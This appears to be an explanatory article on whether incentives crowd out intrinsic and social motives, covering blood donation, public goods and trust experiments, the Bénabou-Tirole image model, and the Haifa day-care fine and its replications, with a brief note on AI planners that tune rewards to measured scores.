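# Can incentives tuned to win cooperation or approval erode the motives they rely on?

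## The question and the ideas it needs

Crowding out occurs when an incentive weakens a motive. An incentive is a reward or penalty that someone attaches to an act to get more or less of it. A motive is a person's willingness to do the act without any incentive, whether from enjoyment, concern for others or a sense of duty. Researchers have argued since 1970 over whether paying people to give blood weakens their motive to give it.

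In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson tested this by inviting 262 students at Gothenburg University in Sweden, none of them yet donors, to take the health examination required of new donors. In the group told nothing about money, 43 percent agreed. In a second group, offered 50 kronor (about $7), 33 percent agreed. In a third, which could keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity, 44 percent agreed. The difference between the first two groups is not statistically significant. Among women alone, the share fell significantly, from 52 percent without the offer of payment to 30 percent with it. However, the study was not designed to compare the sexes, and Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) report in *Incentivizing Blood Donation* that studies with more statistical power did not reproduce the difference.

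Other evidence points the opposite way. *Rewarding Volunteers* describes a field experiment with the American Red Cross in which gift cards worth $5, $10 and $15 made people more likely to give blood, and larger cards had a larger effect. The disagreement matters in practice because fear of crowding out has led policy-makers to advise against paying for healthy or public-spirited acts, according to *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*.

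Do incentives weaken the motives they rely on, and does the loss last after the incentive is removed? Does the loss grow when the planner, meaning whoever sets the incentive, keeps adjusting it to get a better response? Can anyone detect the loss while the response still looks good? The planner may be a manager, a government, or an AI system that tunes rewards to raise contributions, votes or user ratings. The last two questions are pressing for an AI system because it can adjust its incentives continually and has no information beyond what it measures.

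### Where the idea came from

The British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss opened the debate in 1970 with *The Gift Relationship*, which compared Britain, where donors gave blood unpaid, with the United States, where he estimated that buyers paid for about half of all units. *The Gift of Blood* (Titmuss, 1971), an extract from the book, reported that paid donations in New York City grew from 14 percent of the total in 1952 to 55 percent in 1966. The share from unpaid community volunteers fell from 20 percent in 1956 to about 1 percent in 1966. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, Titmuss concluded that commerce in blood "represses the expression of altruism".

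Titmuss worried about donors' honesty as much as about the amount of blood they gave. Laboratories could not yet detect hepatitis in donated blood, so patients depended on donors to tell the truth about their health, and a donor who needed the money had a reason to lie. A blood bank that tracked only how many pints it collected would have missed this problem. *Wellness testing in blood donation* makes the same argument about free health tests for donors, who may hide a risk factor to get their results.

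Later writers disagree about what Titmuss predicted. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, read him as claiming that payment would reduce or destroy people's willingness to give. Niza and colleagues hold that he predicted only a more dangerous and costly blood supply, not a smaller one. Both readings can be right, since paid donors may replace the volunteers who leave.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked why a market for blood should reduce the altruism in giving, since anyone who wants to give blood for nothing can still do so. In *Altruism and Commerce*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1973) argued that people give partly because a stranger in need has no other way to get blood, and that this reason disappears once money can buy it. As evidence, Singer noted that donations in England and Wales rose by 31 percent between 1961 and 1967, while American blood banks that relied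 mainly on unpaid donors collected less than before. Singer conceded that this was inconclusive, because nobody could isolate the effect of payment from the other differences between the two systems.

Arrow treated altruism as a scarce resource that society should not use up recklessly. On that view, a payment saves altruism for occasions when nothing else will do. Singer thought altruism was more likely to waste away from lack of use, in which case the same payment would weaken it.

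Psychologists reached a similar idea independently. In 1971 Edward Deci published three small experiments as *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*. Intrinsic motivation comes from the activity itself, such as from interest or enjoyment. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes how Deci measured it. In the first experiment, 24 students worked on spatial puzzles over three sessions. Midway through each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and an observer secretly timed how long each student kept working on the puzzles when they could read magazines instead. One group earned $1 for each puzzle solved in the second session, and nobody earned anything in the third.

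Behaviourists of the day predicted that the paid students would return to their starting level once the money stopped. Deci predicted that they would fall below it, and they did. But the unpaid students also lost some interest, and the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. A second experiment, with eight headline writers at a college newspaper, had a similar result. In a third, praise instead of money did not reduce interest. Ryan and colleagues, one of whom later built a theory of motivation with Deci, describe these studies as far from definitive.

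According to Frey and Jegen, the two literatures developed without citing each other. The economist Bruno Frey joined them in the 1990s, and "crowding out" became the economists' term for what psychologists had called the hidden cost of reward. Frey also argued that penalties and regulations could weaken a motive just as payments could, and that an incentive people experienced as supportive could strengthen one, which is called crowding in. Frey and Jegen contrast this crowding effect with the price effect, the ordinary tendency of people to do more of what pays better. When the two effects oppose each other, the larger one determines how behaviour changes.

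### Separability and how it fails

Arrow's objection rests on an assumption that economists seldom state, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) call separability in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*. It means that an incentive changes behaviour only by changing what a person gains or loses from an act. The person's existing motive stays the same, and its effect adds to that of the incentive.

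Suppose a resident gives 10 hours a month to a local project, and each unit of subsidy, taken alone, adds one hour. Under separability, a subsidy of 5 brings the total to 15 hours.

Categorical crowding out is a loss caused by the presence of an incentive, whatever its size. If any subsidy cuts the hours that the motive contributes by 3, a subsidy of 1 leaves the project with 8 hours, fewer than it had with no subsidy. Marginal crowding out grows with the incentive. If each unit of subsidy cuts the motive's contribution by 0.4 hours, a subsidy of 5 cuts it by 2 hours and the total comes to 13.

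| Subsidy | Hours under separability | Hours with categorical crowding out | Hours with marginal crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | 13 |

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes write the strength of the motive under a subsidy *s* as λ₀(1 + λc + λm*s*), where λ₀ is the motive before any subsidy, λc is the categorical effect and λm is the marginal effect. In the example, λ₀ is 10, and the effects, each taken alone, are −0.3 for the categorical and −0.04 for the marginal. Because both effects multiply λ₀, the people who cared most at the start lose the most, which fits three experiments that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite. Either effect can also be positive, in which case the formula describes crowding in.

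With a subsidy of 5, hours go up in every column of the table. A planner who saw them rise from 10 to 12 would think the subsidy had succeeded and have no sign that the motive had dropped from 10 to 7. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that researchers who see an incentive change behaviour in the intended direction often mistakenly infer that it crowded nothing out. To detect the loss, they would have to compare the 12 hours with the 15 that an intact motive would have produced, which nobody observes directly.

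An experiment can sometimes give a rough measure of social preferences, the motives that concern other people, such as altruism, reciprocity and fairness. In a public goods game, each player keeps money or pays it into a fund that benefits everyone. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they pay in and divides it equally. If all four pay in everything, each ends with 20. A player who keeps the 10 coins while the others pay in everything ends with 25, so selfish players pay nothing, and if all four are selfish, each ends with 10. In other versions a selfish player would pay in something, and the experimenter can calculate how much. The measure of social preferences is the amount players contribute above the selfish level.

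The economists Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala ran a game of this second kind with 192 German students, and in some rounds offered a bonus to whoever contributed most. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reanalysed the results. Without a bonus, selfish players would have contributed 25 units, and the students averaged 37. With a high bonus, selfish players would have contributed 50, and the students averaged 53. The high bonus raised contributions by 16 units, but the amount students gave beyond the selfish level fell from 12 units to 3. A low bonus barely changed contributions.

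The reanalysis attributes part of the shortfall to each kind of crowding out. The existence of a bonus removed an estimated 21 percent of the students' social preferences, and each further unit of bonus had an estimated 26 percent less effect than it would have had under separability. This split is less certain than the shortfall itself because it comes from a straight line through only two bonus sizes. The surplus is also an imperfect measure because it counts confused players as generous.

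The same method can also show incentives strengthening social motives. In a game about a shared natural resource, the economist Juan Camilo Cárdenas found that, without a fine, Colombian villagers took 44 percent less than selfish players would have taken. Under a small fine, they took 55 percent less than selfish players would have taken under the same fine. Raising the fine changed almost nothing, so having a fine seems to have mattered more than its size. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes read this as categorical crowding in. Cárdenas thought the fine had alerted the villagers to their common stake.

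### What happens to the motive afterwards

These figures don't show whether a weakened motive recovers after the incentive ends. People have several motives for most acts, and an incentive can make one of them less prominent only while it is in force. Or it may change the person, who then cares less even after it ends. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate the difference with their own diets. Both lived in Italy when they wrote, and they ate more pasta there than they had at home. If they went back to potatoes in Santa Fe or arepas in Bogotá, their taste for pasta had depended on the place, but if they kept eating pasta, their preferences had changed.

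Erosion can also happen to a group. A norm is a group's shared expectation about how its members behave and ought to behave, and an incentive can change it by making generous acts look as if they were done for the reward. The group's make-up can also change, as when paid donors arrive and volunteers leave, even if no individual becomes less generous. *The Price of a Price* (Janssen and Mendys, 2001) models the social side of blood donation in a society of altruists and egoists who all want the approval of others.

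Group erosion can spread because many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect enough others to do so. Suppose one person pays into a common fund as long as half the group does, and another as long as two thirds do. When a few contributors drop out, the second person stops, and that may make the first stop too. Expectations can also encourage cooperation. Singer cites an experiment in which drivers more often stopped to help a woman with a broken-down car if they had just passed a man helping another woman change a tyre.

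To tell a dormant motive from a lasting loss, a researcher can run a withdrawal test, which removes the incentive and compares behaviour with the period before it and with people who never had it. Deci's puzzle experiment did this, but the Gothenburg study measured only responses while the incentive was on offer. Niza and colleagues say that psychologists generally look for crowding out after a reward ends, and economists look for it while the reward is on offer. The two groups can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether crowding out has occurred. If behaviour stays low after the incentive is removed, a withdrawal test alone doesn't show whether individuals changed or a norm did.

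A change in when people donate can also be mistaken for a change in their motivation. *Rewarding Altruism?*, an earlier version of the Red Cross paper, reports that donations dipped just after the rewards ended. Some donors had moved their visits to catch the offer. The published version found no long-term effect. Goette and Stutzer, in *Blood Donations and Incentives*, followed more than 10,000 previous donors and found that lottery tickets raised donations, with no fall afterwards. Pooled studies of many kinds of incentive have more mixed results.

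### Planners that learn

An AI system can take over the planner's job through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which it tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score higher. It doesn't need to be told how people will respond. It might try a small bonus in one round and a large one in the next, and come to favour whichever scores higher.

The result then depends on the score. The score could be measured cooperation, which is the cooperation a planner records while the incentive is in force. It could also be approval, meaning a vote, rating or stated preference in favour of the planner's rule or an AI system's answer. If the score were contributions in the German students' game, such a system would settle on the high bonus, because 53 units is more than 37. The score would not include the fall in the students' surplus from 12 units to 3.

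## How an incentive can change the motive behind an act

The German students' surplus may have shrunk because the bonus lowered their opinion of whoever offered it, made the game look like a contest, or felt like pressure. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes sort such explanations into four mechanisms. People may infer something about whoever set the incentive, use it to judge what kind of situation they are in, feel that it threatens their autonomy, or gradually learn new preferences from living with it.

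Of the fifty experiments in their survey, about half fit the cue explanation, 29 percent fit inferences about the planner, 25 percent fit autonomy and 18 percent fit learning. The shares overlap because many experiments fit more than one explanation, and few researchers set out to tell the mechanisms apart. Inferences, cues and feelings of pressure depend on the incentive, so the motive should recover when the incentive is removed, whereas a newly learned preference should persist.

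### What people infer about the planner

People who face an incentive often wonder why someone thought it necessary. A fine may suggest that whoever imposed it expects them to cheat, or wants to keep most of the gains. People who would have repaid trust or kindness then see none to repay. This can only happen if someone chose the incentive and stands to gain from it, as an employer does.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach studied this with 238 German students in a trust game. One student, the investor, sent money to another, the trustee, and the experimenters tripled it. The investor also asked for a specific amount back, and the trustee decided how much to return. In one version, the investor could threaten a fixed fine for returning less than that amount, and the trustee knew whether the investor had chosen to make the threat.

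For a given amount sent, trustees returned less when the investor made a threat, and more when the investor could have made a threat but chose not to. Investors who chose not to threaten earned 50 percent more than those who did, yet only a third made that choice.

The damage depended on how much the investor asked for. When the investor asked for most of the gains, trustees who faced no threat of a fine returned 60 percent of what they could have kept. Those who faced the threat returned 22 percent, and almost half of them returned nothing and paid the fine. When the request left the trustee at least half of the gains, the threat made no significant difference. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes take this to mean that trustees were reacting more to an unfair demand than to distrust.

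They also offer a simpler explanation, that paying the fine is cheaper for a selfish trustee than complying with a large request. This could explain why the threat failed to raise returns when the request was large, but not why returns fell below the level without a threat, because a selfish trustee facing a large request returns nothing with or without the threat.

A small fine can reveal as much distrust as a large one while giving people less reason to comply, so under this mechanism, small incentives should backfire more often. But a large reward may lead people to suspect that the task is unpleasant. The motive should recover after the incentive ends, though people may hold a grudge if the same planner stays in charge, so it should recover more fully under a new one.

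### What kind of situation it is

An incentive can also do harm when the person who benefits from it did not choose it. Daniel Houser and colleagues ran a similar game with 532 American students. In some sessions the investors chose whether to threaten a fine, and in others the experimenters assigned the threat. When the request was large compared with the fine, the threat reduced what trustees returned in both cases. Trustees could learn nothing about the investor from an assigned threat, so distrust cannot be the whole explanation. Houser and colleagues concluded that the students treated the fine as the price of acting selfishly and used that price as an excuse to do so.

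An incentive can change the motive behind an act through what Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call moral disengagement. People follow different rules with family, at work and in a market, and they look for cues to which rules apply. A price is a cue that market rules apply, and under those rules people can pursue their own gain with a clear conscience. In the best-known suspected case, parents were fined for collecting their children late from day care, which may have made lateness seem like a service they could buy.

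A team of anthropologists and economists found more direct evidence that moral motives recede, in a study of 428 people in fifteen societies, from hunter-gatherers to American students. In one game, a player divided a sum of money with someone who had no say. In another, an onlooker could pay to fine a player whose division seemed unfair. Although the threat of a fine gave players a reason to be more generous, they gave significantly more in only two societies and significantly less in four. In Accra, Ghana, players gave 30 percent less with the onlooker present, even though onlookers fined 41 percent of the divisions.

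With an onlooker present, players seem to have thought less about their religion's teaching and more about their own finances. Without an onlooker, Muslims and Christians gave 23 percent more than people who belonged to no world religion. With one, this gap shrank to 7 percent of its earlier size. Players with more children to support for a given income also gave noticeably less than others when there was an onlooker, but hardly less when there wasn't. However, everyone played the game with the onlooker last, so experience of the earlier games may have contributed to these changes.

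If the presence of a price is the cue, a payment should crowd out the same amount of motivation whatever its size. Small payments should then backfire most, because they do the least to offset that loss. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found this pattern when they gave 160 Israeli students 50 questions from an IQ test. Students who earned a very small amount for each correct answer did worse than those who earned nothing, while larger payments improved performance. The result doesn't show that the price works as a cue, because any mechanism that crowds out motivation regardless of payment size would produce it.

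When a price changes how people see a situation, that view can persist after the price is removed, so their earlier behaviour may not return. In an experiment with 84 German students, Bernd Irlenbusch and Dirk Sliwka found that pay per unit of output reduced the effort workers put in for an employer, and that effort stayed lower after this form of pay ended.

### Threats to autonomy

Someone who already wants to do something may experience a reward, a deadline or close supervision as pressure. The activity then feels less like a choice and more like compliance. This can happen even when the person doesn't suspect the motives of whoever set the incentive. In one experiment, children under two readily helped an adult reach an object, but after they had received a toy for helping, they helped 40 percent less often. The children probably didn't see the toy as a sign of distrust.

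In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) tested how adults respond to control. They paired 804 Swiss students, with one in each pair acting as the agent, like an employee, and the other as the principal, like an employer. The agent chose how much to produce, which cost the agent money and benefited the principal. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require a minimum amount or leave the agent free. The experimenters set this minimum and varied it between groups.

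In one experiment, many agents produced more when a principal left them free than when the principal required a minimum output. Selfish agents would have produced nothing when free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so a principal who expected selfishness would always require the minimum. When a minimum was required, more than half of the agents produced only that amount, whether it was low, medium or high. Principals who imposed the low minimum earned half as much as those who left the agent free, and those who imposed the medium one earned a third less. A higher minimum reduced profits less because it forced more output from agents who did only what was required.

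Most of the agents who reacted badly told the experimenters that they saw control as a sign of distrust. They were right, because the principals who imposed a minimum did expect less of them. Imposing a minimum therefore both threatened the agents' autonomy and revealed the principal's distrust, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the bad reactions. The experiment also tested a restriction, which may feel more controlling than a payment.

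The result suggests that a planner who observes people only under control could mistake an effect of the control for evidence that it was needed. A principal who expected little from agents imposed the minimum, and most of them produced no more than that, which seemed to confirm the principal's low expectations. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that the same group of people could settle into either a trusting or a distrustful pattern, and that the distrustful one leaves them worse off.

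An incentive's effect on autonomy depends on how controlling it feels, not necessarily on its size. A large reward can still raise output by outweighing the lost interest. The motive should recover once the pressure ends, but the evidence is less reassuring. Deci looked for lost interest in puzzles after the money had stopped, and the toddlers became less helpful after they had received their toys. Neither result shows whether the loss lasted more than a short time.

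### Good deeds as evidence of character

People also do good partly to look good, in other people's eyes or their own. A payment gets in the way, because onlookers can no longer tell whether someone acted from kindness or for the money. The economists Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. In simplified form, a person acts when

*v* + *y* + *r* ≥ *c*

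where *v* is how much the person values the act itself, *y* is the payment, *r* is the value of the good impression it makes, and *c* is its cost. The important feature is that *r* depends on *y*, since the same act makes a different impression when it is paid.

Suppose a donor rates the burden of giving blood, in time and discomfort, at 10. The donor values helping patients at 4 and making a good impression at 7. These benefits total 11, so the donor gives blood. The blood bank then offers a payment of 2, and the value of the impression falls to 3. The donor still values helping patients at 4, but the benefits now total 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, so the donor stays at home.

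The same reasoning applies when people choose how much to contribute. If people want to look kind but don't mind looking greedy, and greed and kindness are unrelated, the average contribution in the model is

*v* + *my* + *μ* / (1 + *θ*²*y*²)

Here *v* is the average motive for the act itself, *m* is the average value that people place on a unit of reward, and *μ* is how much they care about looking kind. *θ* measures how widely people differ in greed compared with how widely they differ in kindness. A large *θ* means that a paid contribution is poor evidence of kindness. One of Bénabou and Tirole's own illustrations sets *v* at 4, *m* at 3, *μ* at 44 and *θ* at 0.2, and the formula then gives these results:

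| Reward | From the motive itself | From the reward | From image | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 44 | 48 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 22 | 41 |
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 8.8 | 42.8 |
| 15 | 4 | 45 | 4.4 | 53.4 |

A reward of 5 adds 15 units, but the loss of image takes away 22, so contributions fall. Only a much larger reward makes up for the loss. If people cared less about looking kind, with *μ* at 20 instead of 44, every increase in the reward would raise contributions.

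In this illustration, even a reward as small as 1 raises contributions, from 48 to 49.3. To explain why small payments sometimes backfire, the model also assumes that people don't want to look greedy. Someone who does a good deed unpaid gives something up, which suggests that money matters little to them. Once the deed becomes profitable, doing it suggests the opposite. If people differ much more in greed than in kindness, even a slight wish not to look greedy can make contributions drop sharply at that point. Outside the laboratory, an act becomes profitable only when the payment exceeds what the person's time is worth, so the drop may come at a payment well above zero.

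An experiment with 161 American students supports the idea that payment affects effort differently when others are watching. The students worked at a task to raise money for charity, some in public and some in private. Paying the students themselves as well as the charity increased effort in private, but in public, paid students working for a well-regarded cause put in less effort than unpaid ones.

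Bénabou and Tirole also thought the Gothenburg blood study fit their model. Payment reduced the share of women who agreed to become donors, but not when they could give the money to charity, in which case 53 percent agreed. The model explains this if women care more than men about looking kind, though larger studies did not reproduce the difference between men's and women's responses.

A planner could offer praise or publicity instead of money, but this raises the same suspicion, because people may be acting for show. Once there is enough publicity, the average gain in the model grows only with the cube root of publicity, so eight times as much publicity doubles the gain.

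In the example, removing the reward restores contributions to 48 because the model doesn't include memory of past rewards. Real people may remember taking the money, and may think of themselves differently as a result.

### Learning to want different things

Learning is the slowest of the mechanisms, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes liken it to acquiring an accent. People pick up preferences from what they see and do repeatedly, especially when young. When a society relies heavily on incentives, the incentives change what people learn from, partly by making generosity look rarer than it is.

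The mere presence of money may lead onlookers to assume that everyone is out for gain. But the size of the payment can matter too, because onlookers can explain a kind act by the payment only if it more than makes up for what the person gives up. A larger incentive can therefore do more damage, which is the opposite of what we would usually expect if the damage came from distrust or market cues.

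Josef Falkinger and colleagues ran a public goods game with 196 Swiss students. In some rounds an incentive rewarded contributors and penalised those who held back, and the students contributed almost exactly what selfish players would have. Without the incentive, students contributed more than selfish players would have, until late in the game. After the incentive ended, students who had had it contributed 26 percent less than those who never had.

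New preferences would produce such a gap, but the students had only a few hours to acquire them. They may have just kept seeing the game as a contest for money. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes accept that other explanations are usually possible, and treat an effect that outlasts the incentive as a clue that preferences have changed.

In a larger experiment, organisers invited 11,379 Swiss students to support two funds for students in need and offered to match some students' donations for one semester. Matching raised contributions while it lasted, but afterwards the students who had experienced it were substantially less likely to give. Over the whole period, the net effect on average contributions was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

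A study of bicycle messengers in Switzerland and the United States examined longer exposure to incentives. In a game unrelated to their work, messengers paid by performance were 12 to 15 percent more likely than other messengers to exploit a partner who had cooperated. Competitive people may prefer employers who pay this way, which would produce the same difference. The researchers limited the comparison to messengers who were unlikely to have chosen their employer for that reason, but the result is still weaker evidence than random assignment would provide.

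### When an incentive strengthens a motive

Each of these mechanisms can also have the opposite effect. An incentive can reflect well on the planner, as when an investor in the trust game declined to threaten a fine. In a game with 179 German students, buyers treated sellers more considerately when the sellers had chosen to offer a right to return goods than when the rules required it.

An incentive can also signal that an act matters morally. Pietro Vertova and Roberto Galbiati told some of the 210 Italian students in a public goods game that they had an obligation to contribute a certain amount, although nothing bound them to do so. The statement raised contributions, and raised them more when paired with a weak incentive. A stronger incentive did not raise them further, and it had no effect without the stated obligation. The incentive seems to have worked by drawing attention to the obligation,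 much as the fine did for the Colombian villagers.

People may feel less controlled by a rule they helped to choose. In a public goods game with 102 Swiss students, a mild penalty had no significant effect when the experimenters imposed it, but players complied much more when they had voted for it. Autonomy could explain the difference, though Bowles and Polanía-Reyes prefer the explanation that players learned from the vote that their peers disapproved of holding back contributions. Groups that vote for a penalty may also be more cooperative to begin with.

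Learning can also make people more generous. Across fifteen small-scale societies, people who took more part in markets made more generous offers in an experimental game. The researchers suggest that trade had taught them to expect mutual benefit from dealing with strangers. The study compared existing societies, so other differences between them could explain the result.

Image concerns strengthen an incentive when avoiding shame matters more than earning honour. Bénabou and Tirole give crime as an example. Most people already obey the law, and obeying it earns little admiration. If a penalty persuades more people to comply, those who still break the law look worse, and the added shame reinforces the penalty. Organ donation is the opposite case. Few people donate, so honour matters more than shame, and the honour fades as more people take part. This loss offsets some or all of the effect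 of a payment.

### What should happen once the incentive goes

If a motive stays weak after the incentive ends, people may have formed a new preference, may hold a grudge against the planner, or may still see the situation as they did under the incentive. Bringing in a new planner would help to separate these explanations, because a grudge should fade but a new preference should not.

| Mechanism | Incentives most likely to backfire | Prediction after removal |
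|---|---|---|
| Inference about the planner | Small ones, or those that serve an unfair demand | Recovery, unless people still distrust the planner |
| Cue to the situation | Small ones | Recovery, unless the new view of the situation sticks |
| Threat to autonomy | Those that feel controlling | Recovery, possibly with a delay |
| Loss of image | Middling ones, or small ones if people fear looking greedy | Recovery |
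| Learning new preferences | Widespread and long-lasting ones | Lasting damage |

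## The day-care fine and other field cases where incentives backfired

The day-care fine is the best-known case of an incentive backfiring outside the laboratory, and one of the few in which researchers kept measuring behavior after removing the incentive. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who also ran the IQ-test experiment, tested whether a small fine would make parents more punctual.

### The Haifa experiment

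In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. The contract gave the opening hours but listed no consequence for parents who came late. When a parent was late, a teacher stayed with the child as part of the job.

For the first four weeks the researchers only recorded late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than 10 minutes late. The other four had no fine. At the start of week 17 the six centres cancelled the fine with a notice that gave no reason.

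The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels per child, and babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Parents rarely came later than half past four, so the fine was roughly the cost of half an hour of babysitting. They paid the fine to the owner with the monthly bill, and the teacher who had waited got nothing extra.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
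|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres with the fine and fell slightly in the others. Relative to the centres without a fine, the increase was about 9.2 late arrivals a week during the fine and 12.5 after it. Cancelling the fine had almost no effect on lateness. The first figure is lower because it includes the early weeks of the fine, when lateness was still climbing. Over the last eight weeks of the fine, the six centres averaged 18.5 late arrivals a week, about the same as after the fine ended.

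Most parents still picked up their children on time. With about 34 children per centre and five days a week, roughly 5 percent of pick-ups were late at the start of the study and 11 percent at the end.

The study covered only ten centres, but lateness rose more in every centre with the fine than in any centre without it. If the fine had made no difference, choosing six centres at random to receive it would have produced that pattern only once in 210 draws.

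An earlier draft of *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) has a slightly weaker result. It covers eleven centres, one more than the published paper, and seven of them had the fine. Lateness at the extra centre hardly changed, averaging 6.25 before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5 afterwards. The draft reports incomplete records at one further centre, whereas the published paper reports them at two and leaves both out. With the extra centre included, lateness still rose relative to the centres without a fine, by about 8.0 during the fine and 10.8 after it, so the conclusion doesn't depend on leaving that centre out.

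### Fear of something worse, or a service to buy

Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation is about what the fine taught parents, not about morality. Before the fine, parents did not know whether a centre would do nothing if they came late too often or refuse to keep the child. The fine gave them reason to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Over three or four weeks they tried coming late more often, met no further reaction, and carried on. After the fine ended, they still believed that the centre would do nothing worse.

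The paper models this as a game between parents and an owner. A severe owner can expel a child, while a mild one can only charge the fine. Parents think the two types are equally likely. They value being late more than the fine but much less than their child's place, so they keep lateness just low enough that neither type of owner would act. An owner who then charges the fine reveals that she is mild, because a severe owner would have expelled someone. From then on, parents are as late as they like, even if she later drops the fine.

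The parents in this game are completely selfish. They had been punctual because of a vague threat, which the fine replaced with a smaller, more definite one. If this is what happened in Haifa, the fine did not weaken any motive, so the most famous example of crowding out has been misclassified.

The second explanation, which made the study famous, is moral. At first, parents may have seen the waiting teacher as generous and felt they shouldn't take advantage. Once lateness had a price, they could buy as much as they wanted without guilt.

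This easily explains the increase but has trouble explaining why lateness stayed high after the fine ended. The teacher's extra time was free again, so parents' old restraint should have returned. Gneezy and Rustichini thought it unlikely that four weeks was too short for that, since lateness had taken only two or three weeks to double. They therefore proposed a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", but admitted that using three norms to explain three facts "may not look optimal".

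They also suggested that lateness could sustain itself. The first late parent keeps a teacher from going home, but a second adds almost no trouble. Parents who come on time to spare the teacher have less reason to do so once others are often late. The fine may only have started this process, in which case removing the fine would not have stopped it.

Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not settle whether the fine had eased parents' fear of a harsher penalty or made lateness feel like a service they could buy, but other experiments could. One centre could tell parents that it never acts on lateness, without charging them for it. If fear had kept them punctual, lateness should rise. Another centre could introduce the fine and a clear rule that a child loses their place after a fourth late pick-up in a month. Fearful parents would then have no new reason to be late often, but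 parents who felt they were buying a service should still come late up to three times. Changing the owner after the fine ended would also help, because parents could no longer rely on what they had learned about the old one.

### Doubts about the study and attempts to repeat it

The Israeli game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2005), in *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'*, cited the study as an appealing result that economists had accepted too easily. In passages that the economics website Econlib quoted, he wrote that he found it hard to believe that the experiment could have run as described in a country where "rules are rarely enforced". He objected that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records for accuracy, and that he was not allowed to talk with the teachers. He also criticised economists who had publicised the result without examining it. One whom he quoted had described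 a single centre that charged for every minute of lateness, but the study covered more than one centre, and none charged by the minute.

Nick Brown, a critic of weak research in psychology, has also found it hard to believe that the study took place exactly as described. One reason is that the number of children in each centre seems to stay the same for 20 weeks, with no mention of children who joined, left or fell ill. However, the paper gives only one figure per centre, which may be the number enrolled. Daily attendance records would show whether absences affected the counts. Brown and Rubinstein question how the researchers collected and reported the data, but their doubts don't establish that any of the figures are wrong.

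The closest thing to a reply is a second experiment, reported in Gneezy and Rustichini's *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), which included some changes that Rubinstein had suggested. Most notably, the managers agreed that Rubinstein could call them and ask about the study. The researchers also answered the point about enforcement. The centres belonged to an organisation that recommended either no fine or a fine of 10 shekels, and parents interviewed by one of the researchers confirmed that the centres had collected the money.

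The new study again covered ten centres, six of them with a fine, this time for 18 weeks. Lateness rose in the centres with the fine and stayed flat in the others. After the fine ended, lateness in those six centres rose further, this time by a statistically significant amount. But the write-up is a short draft, with a fuller analysis promised, and the same two researchers ran both experiments.

The second study also recorded each family separately. Lateness increased most in families that had already been late most often. This counts slightly against the moral explanation, because the more punctual families presumably had stronger scruples to lose. It doesn't rule the explanation out, since the families who were often late may also have had the most use for extra time.

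In *Is a fine still a price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the effect with a survey. They described the day-care situation to workers on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked how they would behave. Some read about one of two fines and others about a measure that appealed to social norms. People expected to be late less often with a fine, and to go back to their earlier behaviour once it ended. A second survey, about reporting income for tax, had similar results.

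The survey supports neither of the main explanations. The fines did not change people's concerns about unspecified consequences in the way the first explanation predicts, and there was very little sign that they weakened social motives. But the survey is not a field experiment, as Metcalf and colleagues note, and it is a weak test of what happened in Haifa. It measures what people think they would do, and most people think fines deter. A parent whose sense of obligation faded over several weeks might not have predicted that change.

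### A fine that reduced lateness

Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining parents for late pick-ups at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. They estimate that late pick-ups fell by about 40 percent, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013.

The town's fine differed from the Haifa one in almost every respect. It rose with the length of the delay and with family income, from 1 euro per quarter-hour for the poorest families to 10 euros for the richest. A couple who both worked full time at the minimum wage would pay 12 euros for being an hour late, more than either earned in that time. Parents had helped design the scheme over a year, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The town also warned that it might exclude the children of parents who kept coming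 late, but it didn't say exactly when it would do so.

Deschamps and Pénin think all of these features mattered. The warning is directly relevant to the first explanation of the Haifa result, because it left parents unsure of the worst that could happen, even though the town had not yet excluded anyone. The appeal to consideration for staff fits the moral explanation, and a larger fine should deter more people under either explanation. The town introduced all of these features at once, so its results can't be attributed to any one of them.

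The estimate is also uncertain. Only 11 of the 32 centres had usable records for 2012, and the researchers scaled those up to the whole town. Across these 11 centres, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 to 157, but they rose in three centres and didn't change in a fourth. The study also had no control group from a comparable town without a fine. However, directors may have missed some late pick-ups in 2012, when nobody was billing for them, in which case the true fall was larger.

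### How much the day-care result can support

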